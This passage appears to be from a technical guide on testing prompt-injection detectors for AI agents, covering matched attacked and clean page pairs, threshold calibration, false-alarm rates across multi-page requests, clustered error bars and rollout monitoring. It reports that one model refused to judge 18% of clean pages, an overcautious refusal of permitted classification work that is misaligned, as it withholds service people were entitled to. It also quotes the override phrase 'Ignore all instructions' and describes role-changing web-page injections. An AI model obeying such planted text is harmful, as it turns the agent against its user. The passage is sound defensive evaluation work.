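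The injections should appear at varying positions in inputs that outsiders can write. Most injected copies of a request should contain only one injection, since that is the hardest case for any rule that counts or averages verdicts. A smaller set with several differently worded injections per request tests the policy of dropping flagged inputs and continuing with the rest.

Matching matters because a detector can exploit any other difference between the two groups. If the benign requests contained office mail and the injected ones contained web pages, a detector could do well just by recognising web-page code. Pairs also show how many detections the injection actually caused. For the running example, the worst-of rule would give these results:

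| | Clean copy flagged | Clean copy passed |
|---|---|---|
| Injected copy flagged | 18.1% | 73.6% |
| Injected copy passed | 0.1% | 8.2% |

The detection rate is the sum of the top row, 91.7%. But in about a fifth of those cases, the system would also have stopped the request without the injection.

*BrowseSafe++* contains 38,675 matched pairs, though each input is a single web page. Each pair has an attacked page and a clean page with the same user task. In 32,187 pairs, the injection comes from a production website that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept the wording of these injections and rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy. The other pairs use injections from an earlier benchmark.

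The selection probably favours injections that are easy to recognise. A production page could enter the collection only if an injection classifier flagged it or it matched a list of suspicious patterns. Three language models then voted twice each, and the page needed at least four of the six votes. Injections that these checks missed are not included, so detection rates may be lower on the real web than in this collection.

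### Separating calibration from testing

Both copies of a request must go into the same set, and requests that share a document should too. If the same newsletter appears in both the tuning set and the test set, the builder is tuning the threshold on part of the test data.

The injections in the two sets should also differ. Jacob and colleagues used different source datasets for training and evaluation. They also introduced the injected instructions with ten phrases in training, such as "Ignore all instructions", and eleven others in evaluation, so a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the phrases.

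Splitting requests by date is stricter still. Choosing the threshold on older requests and testing it on newer ones gives a fairer estimate of future performance, because attacks change. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks that try to give the agent a new role rose from 21% of distinct production injections in late 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026. Of the 614 combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal in the production injections, 133 first appeared in 2026.

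### Results on matched pages

The table compares two detectors on the 9,175 test pairs in *BrowseSafe++*. One is the benchmark's own text detector, a small model with 0.8 billion parameters, and the other is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, prompted to classify each page. An accessibility tree is a structured description of a page, originally meant for software such as screen readers.

The values in the last two columns are calculated. The share of attacked pages flagged follows from the published accuracy and FPR. The last column applies the worst-of rule to ten clean pages, assuming independent errors.

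| Detector | Page format | Clean pages flagged | Attacked pages flagged | Clean ten-page requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B detector | HTML | 1.35% | 98% | 12.7% |
| 0.8B detector | Markdown | 7.40% | 94% | 53.6% |
| 0.8B detector | Accessibility tree | 5.77% | 92% | 44.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | 14.32% | 97% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Markdown | 15.10% | 97% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accessibility tree | 13.82% | 96% | 77.4% |

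With GPT-6 Astra as the detector, the worst-of rule would interrupt about four in five harmless requests that involve reading ten pages. The builder couldn't fix this by raising a threshold, because the prompt calls for a yes-or-no label. The true share may be lower if false alarms cluster in the same requests.

The small detector does have an adjustable threshold, and at a stricter setting, also chosen on calibration pairs, it flagged between 0.83% and 1.24% of clean pages. By the same arithmetic, it would flag 8% to 12% of requests containing ten clean pages. Detection remained at 97% on HTML but fell to about 84% on Markdown. The comparison with Astra probably favors the small detector, because it was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection.

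The detector should be tested on the format the assistant reads. The small detector raised over five times as many false alarms on the same pages in Markdown as in HTML, even with a separate threshold for each format. The format also affects which attacks the models catch. Detection of explicit instructions to ignore earlier ones was only about four points lower in Markdown than in HTML, while detection of attempts to change the agent's role or preferences was around 14 to 16 points lower.

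Missing verdicts can change the result even more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge 18% of the clean HTML pages and 42% of the attacked ones. Its FPR was 6.5% on the pages it judged, but 23.6% when refusals were counted as flags. If refusals were independent, about 87% of clean ten-page requests would contain at least one refusal. The test should therefore handle missing verdicts the same way the live system will.

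The test should also measure whether users still get their tasks done. In a *BrowseSafe++* trial, the small detector screened pages for an agent and replaced flagged pages with a notice. The detector flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and the agent's completion rate on clean tasks fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. A false alarm therefore seems to have usually made the agent fail the task. Each task centred on one page, so losing one page might affect an agent that reads ten less.

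Like Liu's results, these detection rates are upper bounds, because injections that attackers revise against a particular target succeed far more often than fixed ones.

### Comparing detectors at a low false-positive rate

The best detector for requests with one input may be a poor choice for requests with twenty. To flag at most 1% of benign requests with 20 inputs, the builder needs an FPR of 0.05% per input, and detectors can change places between 1% and 0.05%. Jacob and colleagues trained versions of their detector on two sizes of Google's FLAN-T5 language model:

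| Benign texts flagged | Smaller model: injections caught | Larger model: injections caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70.7% | 55.6% |
| 0.5% | 62.9% | 46.3% |
| 0.1% | 34.7% | 40.6% |
| 0.05% | 20.8% | 35.7% |

The smaller model is clearly better at 1%, but the larger one catches far more injections at 0.05%. A third version, based on DeBERTa, caught 31.5% of injections at 0.1% and had no usable threshold at 0.05%.

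A developer's own figures are a poor substitute for this test. Meta reported that PromptGuard caught 71% of injections at a false positive rate of 1%, but Jacob and colleagues measured 12.8%.

Overall measures can also lead to choosing the wrong detector. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* tested detectors on a mixture of injections and harmless look-alikes. A simple classifier based on word frequencies had the best macro-F1, which weights performance on benign and injected texts equally. At an FPR of 1%, however, it caught 23% of injections, while a fine-tuned DeBERTa model caught 35%.

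The DeBERTa figure is the average of three versions trained on different samples. Their results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so a single training run would have been weak evidence for choosing either detector.

A builder who fixes the threshold before testing can miss the target false positive rate, unlike researchers who choose theirs on the test data, and should report the rate measured in the test.

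### Error bars from whole requests

Suppose a test contains 500 benign requests with 20 inputs each, and the detector flags 100 of the 10,000 inputs. If the inputs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the per-input false positive rate would be about 0.8% to 1.2%. But if all 100 flags fell in just five requests, the exact interval should be based on five requests out of 500, which makes it much wider, 0.3% to 2.3%.

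Language-model evaluations have the same problem when they ask several questions about one passage. The reading test DROP, for example, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error for DROP was three times as large after accounting for the grouping of questions by passage.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that whether to adjust for clustering should depend on how researchers sampled the data or designed the experiment. The builder samples requests, so the request is the natural unit for clustering.

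*Bootstrapping* is a common way to calculate error bars. The builder draws 500 requests at random from a test of 500, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rates. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each rate gives its error bar. Each drawn request must include all its inputs and injected copies, because ten injected copies of one request are not ten independent tests. If a few users supplied most of the requests, the builder should draw users instead and include all of each user's requests.

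*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the usual 95% confidence interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. For a per-request rate, each request gives one yes or no, so the builder can use an exact binomial interval instead if the requests are independent.

Bootstrapping fails if the test produces no false alarms, because every resample will also contain none, even though the true rate may be above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of no false alarms in n independent requests is (1 − p)^n. This probability is 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3/n.

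If a test of 300 benign requests produces no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be 1%. In Liu's replay of correct tool calls, two detectors blocked none of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, which is compatible with blocking about 3% of similar tasks. Breaking down the results by size raises these upper limits because each group has fewer requests. If 1,000 benign requests are split equally into four size groups, zero false alarms in one group rules out only rates above about 1.2% for that group.

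The main test set in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* has only 40 benign texts, so one false alarm gives a false positive rate (FPR) of 2.5%. Its detection rates at 1% FPR therefore require no false alarms on those texts, but the true FPR could still be around 7%. The paper's other test sets are more informative, with between 339 and 1,993 benign texts.

To compare two rules or detectors, the builder should run both on the same requests and analyse the differences request by request, as Miller recommends for language models. Suppose one rule flags 30 of 1,000 benign requests and another flags 20, with 18 flagged by both. If the builder treats the results as separate samples, the difference of one percentage point has an interval from −0.4 to 2.4, so it could easily be chance. Pairing the results by request narrows the interval to about 0.3 to 1.7, which is fairly good evidence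 that the second rule raises fewer false alarms.

### Rollout and monitoring

No test set covers everything that users do, so the system should start on live traffic in the log-only mode that Cloudflare recommends. The log should contain the score, source and length of every input, the decision for the request, and any missing verdicts. Reviewers also need access to the input text, so the builder has to decide who may read it and how long to keep it. Since the detector doesn't block anything in this mode, restrictions on the assistant's tools should already be in place.

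Reviewing flagged requests reveals false alarms but not missed attacks. Randomly checking unflagged requests helps very little because missed attacks are rare. If one request in 1,000 contains an injection and the system catches 63% of injections, 1,000 unflagged requests will contain about 0.4 missed attacks on average. Planting injections in copies of recent requests, outside the live system, measures the detection rate much faster.

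When the false-alarm rate on logged requests is close to the chosen limit, the builder can turn on the mildest action first. For moderately suspicious prompts, Cloudflare suggests a challenge, which slows the sender down without blocking them. The equivalent for a flagged document is to drop it with a notice.

After launch, the builder needs to monitor the number of inputs per request. A new search tool could double it, which would roughly double the share of benign requests flagged if the threshold stayed fixed.

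Changes in the scores are easier to notice well below the threshold. At 1,000 requests a day with 20 inputs each, a threshold that flags 0.05% of benign inputs produces about ten false alarms a day, so a rise to 12 could be chance. The builder can also count inputs above a lower cutoff, set at the score that 5% of the calibration inputs reached. About 1,000 inputs a day should exceed this cutoff, and a lasting rise to 1,200 would probably be clear within a few days, even if high scores cluster. Counting the inputs from each source separately helps to find the cause.

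A new retriever or mix of documents requires recalibration, just as a new detector version does. A new retriever may return more documents or documents that are more alike, and a new file converter may change the text that the detector scores. Before switching, the builder can run the old and new versions on the same requests and make a paired comparison.

A reviewer can use this checklist:

- Does the test use complete requests of realistic sizes?
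- Do the injected and clean copies differ only in the injection?
- Did the builder fix the thresholds before running the test set?
- Does the report give the FPR and the detection rate together, by request size and by source?
- Does it show how often the detector flagged the input that contained the injection?
- Does the test treat missing verdicts as the live system does?
- Do the error bars treat requests as the unit, with a limit of about 3/n where there were no false alarms?
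- Who reviews flagged requests, and who recalibrates the system after a change?
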